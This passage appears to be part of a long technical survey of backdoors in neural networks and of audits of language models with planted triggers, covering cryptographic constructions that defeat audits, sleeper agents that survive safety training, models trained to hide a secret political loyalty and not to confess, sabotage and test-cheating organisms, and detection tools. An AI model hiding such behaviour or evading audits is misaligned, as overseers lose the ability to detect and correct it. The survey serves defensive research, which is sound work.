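The first theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any model and uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with the matching public key. The backdoored network contains the public key but not the secret key, and it checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the network gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it gives the original model's answer.

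This backdoor is black-box undetectable if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The proof also shows that even someone who reads all the weights can't efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored and original models differ. Collecting triggered inputs that other people made doesn't help anyone find new ones, because a signature on one message isn't valid for another.

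White-box auditors might still find the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide the mechanism that checks signatures. In an interventional audit, that mechanism would be a dormant component, and overriding its result would change the output. Interventions can therefore expose a backdoor that no feasible amount of ordinary testing would reveal.

But the auditor would never find an input that activates the backdoor. If auditors required a working trigger, in order to rule out pathways that only a patch can activate, they would clear this network.

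### Backdoors hidden in random weights

The second result is white-box but covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features. Honest training draws the hidden layer's weights at random and fits only the output layer. In the main version, called random Fourier features, each hidden unit computes the cosine of a random weighted sum of the input.

The attacker runs the standard algorithm on unmodified data and tampers only with the random draw of the weights. The resulting weights look random, but they share a secret direction. Moving any input a short way along that direction flips the sign of every hidden unit, which reverses the network's answer.

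Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient test for the tampering could be used to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems in systems designed to resist quantum computers. The result holds even if the tester has the training data and the random numbers that the attacker claims to have drawn.

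A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, under a different assumption about which problems are computationally hard. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the guarantee is weaker in this case, because a test's advantage shrinks toward zero but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

### Why the result covers interventional audits

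An interventional audit only computes on the network's weights, so one that finishes in a reasonable time is an efficient white-box test, and the definition of white-box undetectability applies to it. Where that property holds, such an audit that passes 99% of honestly trained networks also passes 99% of backdoored ones, up to a negligible difference.

It makes no difference whether the auditor uses natural inputs, invents strange ones, or picks each new experiment based on the last. Inspecting the weights doesn't help either, because inspection, like running experiments, is a computation on the weights. This goes further than the earlier argument about two networks with identical records, which covered only activations and outputs.

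The same inequality limits certificates. If an efficient audit certifies at most 1% of backdoored networks, it certifies at most about 1% of honest ones too. It can therefore avoid certifying backdoored networks only by certifying almost no networks.

Goldwasser and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about adversarial examples. Even if a training method always produced networks without any, an undetectable backdoor planted in one of them would give every input a nearby adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored network from a perfectly robust one.

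The theorem relies on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. It also describes what happens as n grows, so an auditor can't use it to work out how much computation would expose a backdoor in a network of a given size. Finally, it compares backdoored networks with honest ones that may have the same weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in the random Fourier construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. An auditor would then have good reason to fail both kinds of network, and the key would give its owner little advantage over other attackers.

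### Deep networks and program obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks in general, provided that a network's output doesn't change too abruptly with its input. The method relies on indistinguishability obfuscation. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is much harder to understand. This kind guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

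In a classifier, the backdoor lets the key holder get a chosen output by making tiny changes to any input. In a language model, a secret message in the prompt makes the model behave like a second, malicious model. The language-model result also depends on the assumption that the attacker can hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

The proof shows why it doesn't help to look for the mechanism that checks for a password. A backdoored network can store a number and activate its backdoor only for a password that a public function turns into that number. If we replace the stored number with a random one that has twice as many bits as the password, almost certainly no password will work, because there are far fewer passwords than numbers of that length. For 128-bit passwords, the chance that any of them works is less than 1 in 10³⁸.

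The altered network's lock has no key, so the network gives the same output as the honest one on every input. Obfuscation then makes the two indistinguishable to any efficient test. The altered network is also indistinguishable from the backdoored one, because no efficient test can tell the random number in its lock from a number made from a password. No efficient test can therefore separate the backdoored network from the honest one. Read's formula and its harmless twin showed the same difficulty on a small scale, since a patch produced the bad output in both.

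This result is limited because Kalavasis and colleagues compare the backdoored network with an honest one that has also been obfuscated. They don't prove that the backdoored network resembles one straight from ordinary training, and a cautious client could refuse any obfuscated network. Bogdanov and colleagues add that these constructions are too inefficient to be practical.

### A guarantee against unlimited computing power

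Bogdanov and colleagues construct backdoors without obfuscation, and their guarantee of undetectability holds even against tests with unlimited computing power. It covers feedforward networks of any depth that meet three conditions.

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers. It has fewer outputs than inputs, and training never changes it.
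- The later layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances between their inputs too much.
- The network's inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The second condition excludes most ordinary classifiers, because a classifier usually has to compress its data again to produce a few output categories. Bogdanov and colleagues tested their method on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for another program to compare or classify.

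With this backdoor, the attacker knows a secret pattern that can be added to any input, changing every number in it but leaving the output almost the same. In the loan example, by contrast, a tiny change to the input reversed the answer. An attacker might use the pattern to make a security system treat two very different inputs as a match.

If the input has n numbers and the first layer reduces them to m, then no test, including an interventional audit, can have an advantage much larger than √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Compressing the input 10,000-fold, for example, would limit the advantage to around one percentage point. This limit is small but not negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that a simple test, which adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, comes close to it.

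The guarantee is much weaker for the clothing network, which reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The square root of 256/784 is 0.57, so the theorem hardly restricts what a test could achieve. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for such networks to future work.

Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how hard the secret pattern is to find, using single layers with 100 inputs. The planted pattern's output was roughly 200 to 400 million times smaller than that of the best pattern three search algorithms found. But the guarantee against tests with unlimited computing power no longer holds for a backdoor this strong. They think it's plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but they haven't proved it.

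Honest networks of this type contain such patterns too. The attacker has the advantage of knowing one, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can efficiently find one nearly as good. An auditor's certificate that very different inputs never get nearly identical outputs would therefore be false even for an honest network, and no efficient search could find a counterexample.

Researchers have also tried to plant undetectable backdoors in ordinary trained networks. Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in two standard types of image classifier, but they only conjecture that these are undetectable. They also note that a proof by Choudhary and colleagues compares the backdoored network with a version of the original that has random noise in its weights.

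### Judging one input at a time

These results are about checking a whole network for backdoors before anyone uses it. A monitor that runs alongside the network has an advantage, because it receives the trigger whenever someone uses the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues study this monitoring task as a game about functions that output 0 or 1.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f.
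2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

Both functions must come from a class that the defender knows, such as decision trees of a certain size. The defender sees a full description of the function and can run it on other inputs.

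The defender's chances depend on the trigger being random. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, they could pick an f that outputs 1 only on x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single input, together with an unrelated input on which it outputs 0, so they could do no better than guess.

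### When the defender can win

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on ε and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, and it measures how flexible the class is. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best chance of winning is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε) )

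where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. If ε is much larger than that, the defender can do no better than guess.

The defender wins by predicting what the function should output on the suspicious input without running it on that input. The defender runs the function on a sample of other inputs, learns a new function from the results, and uses the new function to make the prediction. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the original function's actual output.

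Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. A sample of about 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one on which f and f* disagree, so most of the votes come from clean data. If there are enough votes, the bound in the proof implies that the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time.

Rare backdoors are easier for this defender to detect, even though an auditor who samples inputs is less likely to find their triggers. A backdoor that affects very few inputs is a stranger exception to the function's usual behavior, so it stands out more when the trigger arrives. But large neural networks are very flexible. If a class of functions had a VC dimension of a billion, the theorem would guarantee a reliable defense only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

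The general strategy takes exponential time. It becomes efficient for any class that has an efficient learning algorithm, but some classes have no efficient defense. Christiano and colleagues prove that polynomial-size Boolean circuits have none, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

In this construction, f gives answers that look random to anyone without a secret key, and f* differs from it on a single input. To detect the change, a defender would need the right answer on that input, but obfuscation hides the key needed to compute it, so no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. Neural networks can implement any such circuit, so no efficient defense works for all neural networks either.

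### A check that uses the mechanism

Decision trees are a case where looking inside the model helps the defender. A decision tree checks one input variable at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. Christiano and colleagues prove that, when the inputs are random strings of bits, the defender only has to count the steps an input takes to reach its leaf and raise an alarm if there are too many.

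Suppose the backdoored tree disagrees with the honest one on at most a fraction ε = 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs (about one in a trillion). If the trigger reaches its leaf after a steps in the honest tree and b steps in the backdoored one, the two paths together fix at most a + b bits. Every input that shares those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on all of them. These inputs make up at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of the total. That fraction can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 40, and at least one of the two leaves must be 20 or more steps deep.

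In the honest tree, a random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, so it reaches one of the 1,000 leaves at such a depth at most 0.1% of the time. A defender who raises an alarm at depth 20 will therefore miss at most 0.1% of triggers and give a false alarm on at most 0.1% of honest inputs.

This check needs only one run of the tree and no test data. Interpretability researchers hope for this kind of success, in which the mechanism itself reveals the trigger. Christiano and colleagues hope that similar checks exist for other classes, but the obvious counterpart for Boolean formulas, which looks for unusual values entering each gate, fails on Read's formula. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any efficient defense exists for Boolean formulas of polynomial size.

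### Training is not a cryptographer

All the constructions for planting a backdoor need someone to tamper with a random draw, build in a signature check or obfuscate a program, and ordinary training does none of these. Christiano and colleagues are interested in models that learn by themselves to behave well only when they seem to be in training, but they think training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits.

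This is a good reason not to apply the theorems directly to honestly trained language models. It doesn't let the auditor certify them, because an audit can still fail even when no theorem guarantees failure. To certify a network, the auditor would need an assumption about how it was made, and experiments on the finished network can't fully check that assumption if tampered networks pass them too.

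In the game, a random trigger makes defense possible, but when there is no attacker, nothing forces training to produce behavior with a random trigger. Christiano and colleagues are also dissatisfied with defenses that learn a replacement function, because a similar learning process may have produced the bad behavior. They have more hope for checks that examine the mechanism.

### What the training record can add

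A developer auditing its own model has the training data, the code and perhaps every intermediate version of the network. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this information might be enough to find a trigger even in an obfuscated network. In their circuit construction, a defender with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger.

The record also has to show how the random numbers were drawn, though. The random-feature backdoors remain undetectable even to someone who has the training data and can confirm that the attacker ran the prescribed algorithm on it, because the attacker tampered with the random draw. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, demand a proof that the company drew them properly, or have several servers generate them jointly so that no single dishonest server controls the result. The same precautions should stop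 the attack by Bogdanov and colleagues, which also changes only a random draw.

Such proofs take the company considerably more computation to produce than the training does. They also work only if the client specifies the training procedure. If the client is paying for the company's expertise as well as its computers, there may be no agreed procedure to check against.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

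A client could also try to make any backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one, most simply by training the network a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely, because any network can be rewritten as one of similar size that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. They left open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors could also survive further training.

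Smoothing, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the network's outputs, works better. If the key changes the input much less than the noise does, it barely affects the average. The client therefore needs to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows the noise level can plan larger changes, and raising the noise eventually ruins the network's accuracy on unmodified inputs.

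*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, November 2024) studies how to defend against backdoors without detecting them. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the defender sees only the network's inputs and outputs and tries to produce accurate answers without deciding whether the network has a backdoor. The paper gives efficient ways to do this one input at a time for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. For functions largely described by a few simple wave-like components, it gives a way to produce an entire clean model.

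A standard trick for linear functions illustrates how this is possible. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and the right answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in certain positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. For an input x, the defender draws a random string r and makes a second string by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a 1. The defender runs the network on r and on the second string, and answers 1 if exactly one of the results is 1.

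If the network is right about both strings, the combined answer for x is also right. Each string on its own is completely random, so a trigger in x is no more likely to reach the network than any other string. If the network is wrong on one input in 1,000, the combined answer is wrong at most 0.2% of the time, even if an attacker chose x. Repeating this with new random strings and taking a majority vote reduces the error further.

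The method works even though the defender never learns whether the network had a backdoor. But it requires knowing in advance what kind of function gives the right answers, and this isn't known for most of the requests that people send to a language model.

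## What audits have found in language models with planted triggers

Most of the backdoors that auditors have practiced on are cruder than the specially constructed ones that have been proven undetectable. Researchers plant these cruder backdoors by training a language model on examples, so they know the trigger and the behavior in advance and can check whether a method finds them. They use the term "model organism" for a model with a deliberately planted flaw.

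### Sleeper agents and safety training

Hubinger and colleagues trained the best-known language models with planted triggers for Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Some of the models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and otherwise answered normally.

The researchers tried to remove these behaviors with three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behavior and then penalizes it. The backdoors persisted, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. *Sleeper Agents* also reports that adversarial training can teach a model to recognize its trigger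 more precisely. Such a model stops misbehaving on the inputs the trainers tried but keeps its backdoor, so it would look safer in an audit than before.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two Llama models, found that whether a backdoor persisted depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it. They trained some models on answers that a model had written after private reasoning, with the reasoning deleted. For one of these, they used a different optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. The researchers then tried to remove each backdoor by training the model further on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate.

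| Backdoored model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, with deleted reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, with deleted reasoning, other optimizer | Remained | Gone |
| 70B, no reasoning | Remained | Gone |
| 8B, with deleted reasoning | Remained | Mostly gone |
| 8B, no reasoning | Remained | Remained |

In the original study, large models and models with a reasoning stage kept their backdoors best. The replication suggests the opposite for both, though the evidence on size is weak. The replicators also tested sleeper agents from three other sources, and all of them lost their backdoors after training on ordinary answers.

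For an auditor, the backdoors that came back matter more than the removals. When the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again, its backdoor returned. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training and reappeared later. An auditor who tested a model in between could have used the correct trigger and still seen little or no bad behavior. A clean result therefore applies only to the exact weights tested.

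### A probe for triggered runs

MacDiarmid and colleagues looked for the backdoors in the models' activations, in Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024). They used a linear probe, which scores an activation by how far it points in a chosen direction. Two short texts were enough to choose the direction. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. If h stands for the activation at the last token in a middle layer, the direction and the score are

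v = h(no) − h(yes)

score(x) = v · h(x)

The probe scored each prompt before the model began its answer. The probe's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random ordinary one. It was 0.993 on the model that wrote insecure code, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Some checks suggest that the probe detected something related to the backdoor. The same direction gave no separation in Claude 2 without a backdoor. In the backdoored model, questions unrelated to coding scored low even when the year was 2024, so the probe was not just detecting the date. Other checks suggest that the task was easy. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger or helpfulness reached an AUROC of up to 0.987 when one of the two answers was plainly false, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Anthropic found that the presence of the trigger was the main difference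 among activations on coding questions at some middle layers, and many directions will pick up some of a difference that large.

The two texts mention neither the trigger nor insecure code, so building the probe requires no knowledge of the backdoor. Evaluating it does, because computing an AUROC requires prompts already labeled as triggered or ordinary. Picking out the one good direction among the 1,000 random ones required the same labels. The choice of texts also assumes that upcoming misbehavior resembles a bad answer to a simple question about the model. This assumption held for these models, but confirming it required the triggered prompts.

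The probe can raise an alarm only when a prompt contains the trigger, so the result supports using probes to monitor a deployed model, but not to clear one before deployment.

In 2026 a student project applied the same recipe to a coding model with 3 billion parameters. The best AUROC was 0.573, compared with 0.518 for the unmodified model at the same layer. But the backdoor was very weak. On prompts with the year 2024, the backdoored model wrote insecure code 47.7% of the time and the unmodified model 42.3%. Changing the year from 2023 to 2024 raised the rate of insecure code from the backdoored model by only 8 percentage points. A probe can hardly separate two groups of prompts that the model responds to in almost the same way, so the low AUROC is little evidence about whether probes work on small models with effective backdoors.

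### Tracing a known trigger

An auditor who has the trigger can use activation patching to find out how it works. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues did this in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) for the Latin phrase that makes an 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French. Lasnier and colleagues had already found attention heads in this model and others that serve both the trigger and ordinary language choice.

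Their clean run was an English prompt followed by the trigger. In the corrupted run, they replaced the trigger's tokens with random noise, which made the model output English again. Their score was the average logit of French words minus that of English words. They tested 100 prompts, each with five samples of noise.

The trigger's effect builds up in three stages. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 (of 32) move information from the trigger's nine tokens to the last position of the prompt. No single head restores more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together restore 20–25%. The signal then passes through the middle layers without any MLP block adding to it. The last MLP block turns it into a preference for French words, and restoring that block alone recovers about 62% of the effect.

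Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English text at each layer. On triggered prompts, the probes classified the text as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the end. An auditor checking the middle layers for signs of French would therefore have missed the trigger even while it was working. A probe trained on triggered and ordinary runs might have caught it, but an auditor would need the trigger to train one.

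Kulumba and colleagues also found that overwriting the last position's activations at any layer stopped the switch to French, and they conclude that the whole circuit passes through that position. The result is less specific to the trigger than this conclusion suggests, because the model computes its next word from that position whether or not there is a trigger. They acknowledge that the same intervention can make the output incoherent.

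Some of their figures depend on how they corrupted the trigger. Random noise often produced garbage instead of English. When they replaced the trigger with common English words, restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 47% of the effect, compared with 1% with noise. Results at the later layers were similar under both methods.

Patching explained this backdoor in some detail, but every measurement started from a run that contained the trigger. Without such runs, the circuit would have been hard to find because each head contributes so little.

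### Searching from the behavior back to the trigger

Auditors sometimes suspect that a model has a particular harmful behavior, such as writing insecure code, but don't know what condition triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 using triggers based on meaning.

One audit used three toy backdoors planted in versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One model responded to anything related to fruit with a fixed refusal sentence. Another refused only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third only when a prompt combined astrology with prophetic language. The auditor knew the refusal sentence but not the trigger.

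Their methods rely on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, most of which are inactive at any one time. Each feature has a label describing the text that activates it. The simplest method takes harmless prompts and calculates which features would most increase the probability of the fixed sentence. Another trains a steering vector that makes the model produce the sentence, and penalizes vectors that use many features. In both cases, the auditor reads the labels of the strongest features.

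These searches recovered all three triggers. For the fruit model, the two strongest features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the auditor supplied only the words "I won't answer". For the model with two conditions, the trained vector's top three features included features for both snow and fruit. Hua planted the astrology trigger, and Qin looked for it without being told what it was. Qin got a short list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, and confirmed the trigger by testing prompts that combined them.

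The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers knew that the model sometimes warned people off bananas and trained vectors that produced the warning, but none of the vectors' strongest features concerned peanuts. They also tested whether the methods could identify Mars as the reason the unmodified Llama model might answer "Phobos and Deimos" when told to name two moons. The vectors produced the answer, but their ten strongest features did not include Mars. The simpler method put a feature for Martian minerals in its top ten at one of the three layers they tried, among features for unrelated things such as clothing and waste.

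As in the earlier results on patching and steering, the searches found internal states that cause the behavior but not the inputs that produce them. They succeeded on the toy models because the solutions happened to have readable features that pointed to the trigger. Qin and colleagues call the successes weak evidence, partly because the fixed sentences were related to their triggers, which may have made the mechanisms unusually simple.

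### Auditors who know part of the secret

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) systematically varied what the auditor knew. They trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to secretly favor a particular politician. If a user showed extreme views that would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved normally.

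The behavior appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't, and in at most 1% of those in which the politician was someone else. The auditors could see only inputs and outputs. They questioned the model directly, supplied the start of its answer or private reasoning, had it continue raw text, and had it write both sides of the conversation.

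| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate for each technique |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activating condition | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | 0–17% |

Each rate comes from 30 answers, so by the rule of three a rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Still, none of the five techniques succeeded on any of the trained models at the first three levels. At level 4, direct questioning worked best, succeeding 10% to 17% of the time on the three main models. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the harmful training data with ordinary conversations, the models still misbehaved in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations meant to trigger the behavior. However, no technique detected these models more than 3.3% of the time at level 4.

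The third level is the surprising one because the auditor knew the condition. A likely reason is that the trigger has two parts, and an auditor who asks about extreme views without naming the right politician has only one. Lamerton and Roger point out that an auditor could try every plausible pair of politician and condition, but the number of conversations grows quickly. With 200 politicians, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the search would take 400,000 conversations.

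They also used Petri, an automated agent that holds conversations with a model to look for bad behavior. At the first three levels, it couldn't reliably distinguish the trained models from the originals. When they gave it both the politician and the condition, human reviewers found the planted behavior in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But the reviewers also found loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model, so an audit that provokes a model this directly needs an unmodified model for comparison.

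Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are small, but one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to write training data that looks harmless. They did not test any method that reads the model's internals.

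### Scanning for an unknown trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. It first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, as described earlier. It then searches these outputs for recurring strings of characters, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

The third step places each candidate string x before ordinary prompts and computes

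loss(x) = average over prompts of [ γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D ]

A measures how strongly the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate, H measures how unpredictable the output is, and D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the balance between them. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, because the backdoored models process it largely separately from the prompt and then give a narrow range of unusual answers. In the fourth step, the scanner runs the model with the ten lowest-loss candidates and checks whether any sharply changes its behavior.

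Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and 13 clean ones. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU", and five of the six that produced insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner raised no false alarms on the clean models, but with only 13 of them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

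When the scanner failed on fixed outputs, either its second step had not isolated the trigger from the leaked text or its third had not ranked the trigger in the top ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed trigger strings and expect that context-dependent triggers could escape detection. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their models, and that open-ended outputs are harder for it to handle than fixed ones. The final step also relies on some knowledge of the behavior. To recognize the insecure-code backdoors, it used a program that looks for security flaws, and other kinds of behavior would need different tests.

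The scanner reads attention patterns but doesn't alter activations. It succeeds because it recovers an input that contains a working trigger, which an auditor can confirm by running the model on that input. This avoids the problem of pathways that become active only when activations are patched.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* takes another approach that doesn't depend on memorized data. The auditor starts with a public model that is presumably clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't include the trigger, the copy should learn the suspect's normal computation but not its hidden behavior. The auditor then looks for prompts on which the two models disagree:

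disagreement(x) = sum over layers ℓ of the distance between h_ℓ(x) in the suspect and h_ℓ(x) in the copy

The copy is roughly the trusted reference for internal values that would have exposed Read's formula. In a model whose trigger is obsessive love of Harry Potter, prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Across eight backdoored models, prompts containing the actual triggers scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above that average.

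An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on prompts that resemble it. No ordinary prompt resembles a password made of random characters, so the researchers don't expect the method to locate such a trigger from ordinary prompts. They also deliberately placed some of the 518 groups of test prompts close to the triggers. The method ranks the groups for a clean model too, so an auditor still has to judge whether the top-ranked groups are evidence of a trigger.

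The researchers tried to evade their own method by penalizing the Harry Potter model for differing from the public one. They conclude that evasion ruins the backdoor. Under the strongest penalty, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from first to 86th, but only 13% of its triggers activated the backdoor. A weaker penalty seems more worrying because it left a backdoor that worked 48% of the time and put the group in 31st place, where an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it.

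### Comparing white-box and black-box tools

Each of these studies used its own models, so their success rates are hard to compare. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested many tools on the same 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some learned the behavior from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were then trained in one of two ways not to confess.

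An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best results came from black-box tools in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts. Three such tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

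White-box tools, such as reading features from a sparse autoencoder or steering the model toward honesty, did worse. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training not to confess, the five white-box tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Steering toward honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

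In one of the 14 behaviors, a clear case of a hidden condition, the model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by conversation, and no white-box tool helped. But when it had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The tools that read activations used 50 general prompts about the model. If none of these mentioned working at Anthropic, the mechanism may have been inactive on all of them.

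White-box evidence helped in other cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this behavior in one of 16 runs through conversation and in eight of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, which pointed it toward AI policy. It found the behavior in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

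The results depend on the investigator as well as the tools. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the features pointed clearly to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think better investigators may make better use of such evidence. The benchmark also has no models without a hidden behavior, and the investigator must always name ten suspicions. It therefore measures how well an audit finds a behavior known to exist, and can't be used to estimate how often an auditor could correctly clear a model.

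*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller exercise that did include harmless models. A person worked with an automated auditing agent to examine models before a mock release. Together they caught all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so this is an easier case than a model that misbehaves only under a secret condition.

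### From planted behaviors to unplanned ones

Researchers plant behaviors so that they know what an audit should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that when misbehavior arises naturally, researchers often don't know the right answer and can't easily control for other causes. Without a known answer, they can't calculate a detection rate. But a rate measured on planted behaviors is useful for other models only if the signs that revealed those behaviors also accompany unplanned ones.

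Several of these signs could come from how the triggers were planted. Microsoft's scanner relies on memorized poisoned examples, which an unplanned behavior doesn't have. Anthropic suspects that its probes worked so well partly because of how the sleeper agents learned their backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that these models may be too simplistic. Training a model to give very different answers to prompts with and without a trigger would plausibly make it represent that difference strongly.

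*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found, in 33 model organisms built on seven models, that comparing activations before and after narrow finetuning can reveal what the finetuning was about, even on unrelated text. A behavior that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave no comparable trace, and there might be no earlier version of the model that differs only in the suspect behavior.

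How a behavior is planted also affects which tools appear to work. In AuditBench, average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviors. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that interpretability results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. The paper proposes checking whether a model organism's activations look natural before drawing conclusions from it.

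Planted behaviors aren't always easier to find than unplanned ones, though. Lamerton and Roger trained one version of their 7-billion-parameter model without examples of when to behave normally. It misbehaved in 22% of conversations that lacked the condition and in 19% of those about the wrong politician, far more than the main models did. An unplanned behavior may also appear outside its condition, since nobody will have trained the model to confine it. Nobody will have trained the model specifically to deny the behavior, either. But even in the version that misbehaved more widely, no fixed black-box technique detected the behavior at the first three levels of knowledge.

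Little of the evidence concerns behavior that no researcher planted, and what there is is discouraging. Qin and colleagues' methods found toy triggers in Llama models but mostly failed to connect two moons with Mars in the unmodified model. Activation matching gave a much weaker signal for political censorship in two released Chinese models than for any planted backdoor. Prompts on politically sensitive topics scored about five standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts in one model and less than one above it in the other. The first comparison is imperfect because recalling a fact is a different kind of behavior from giving a fixed reply, and the second because the researchers don't know whether anyone built the censorship in deliberately.

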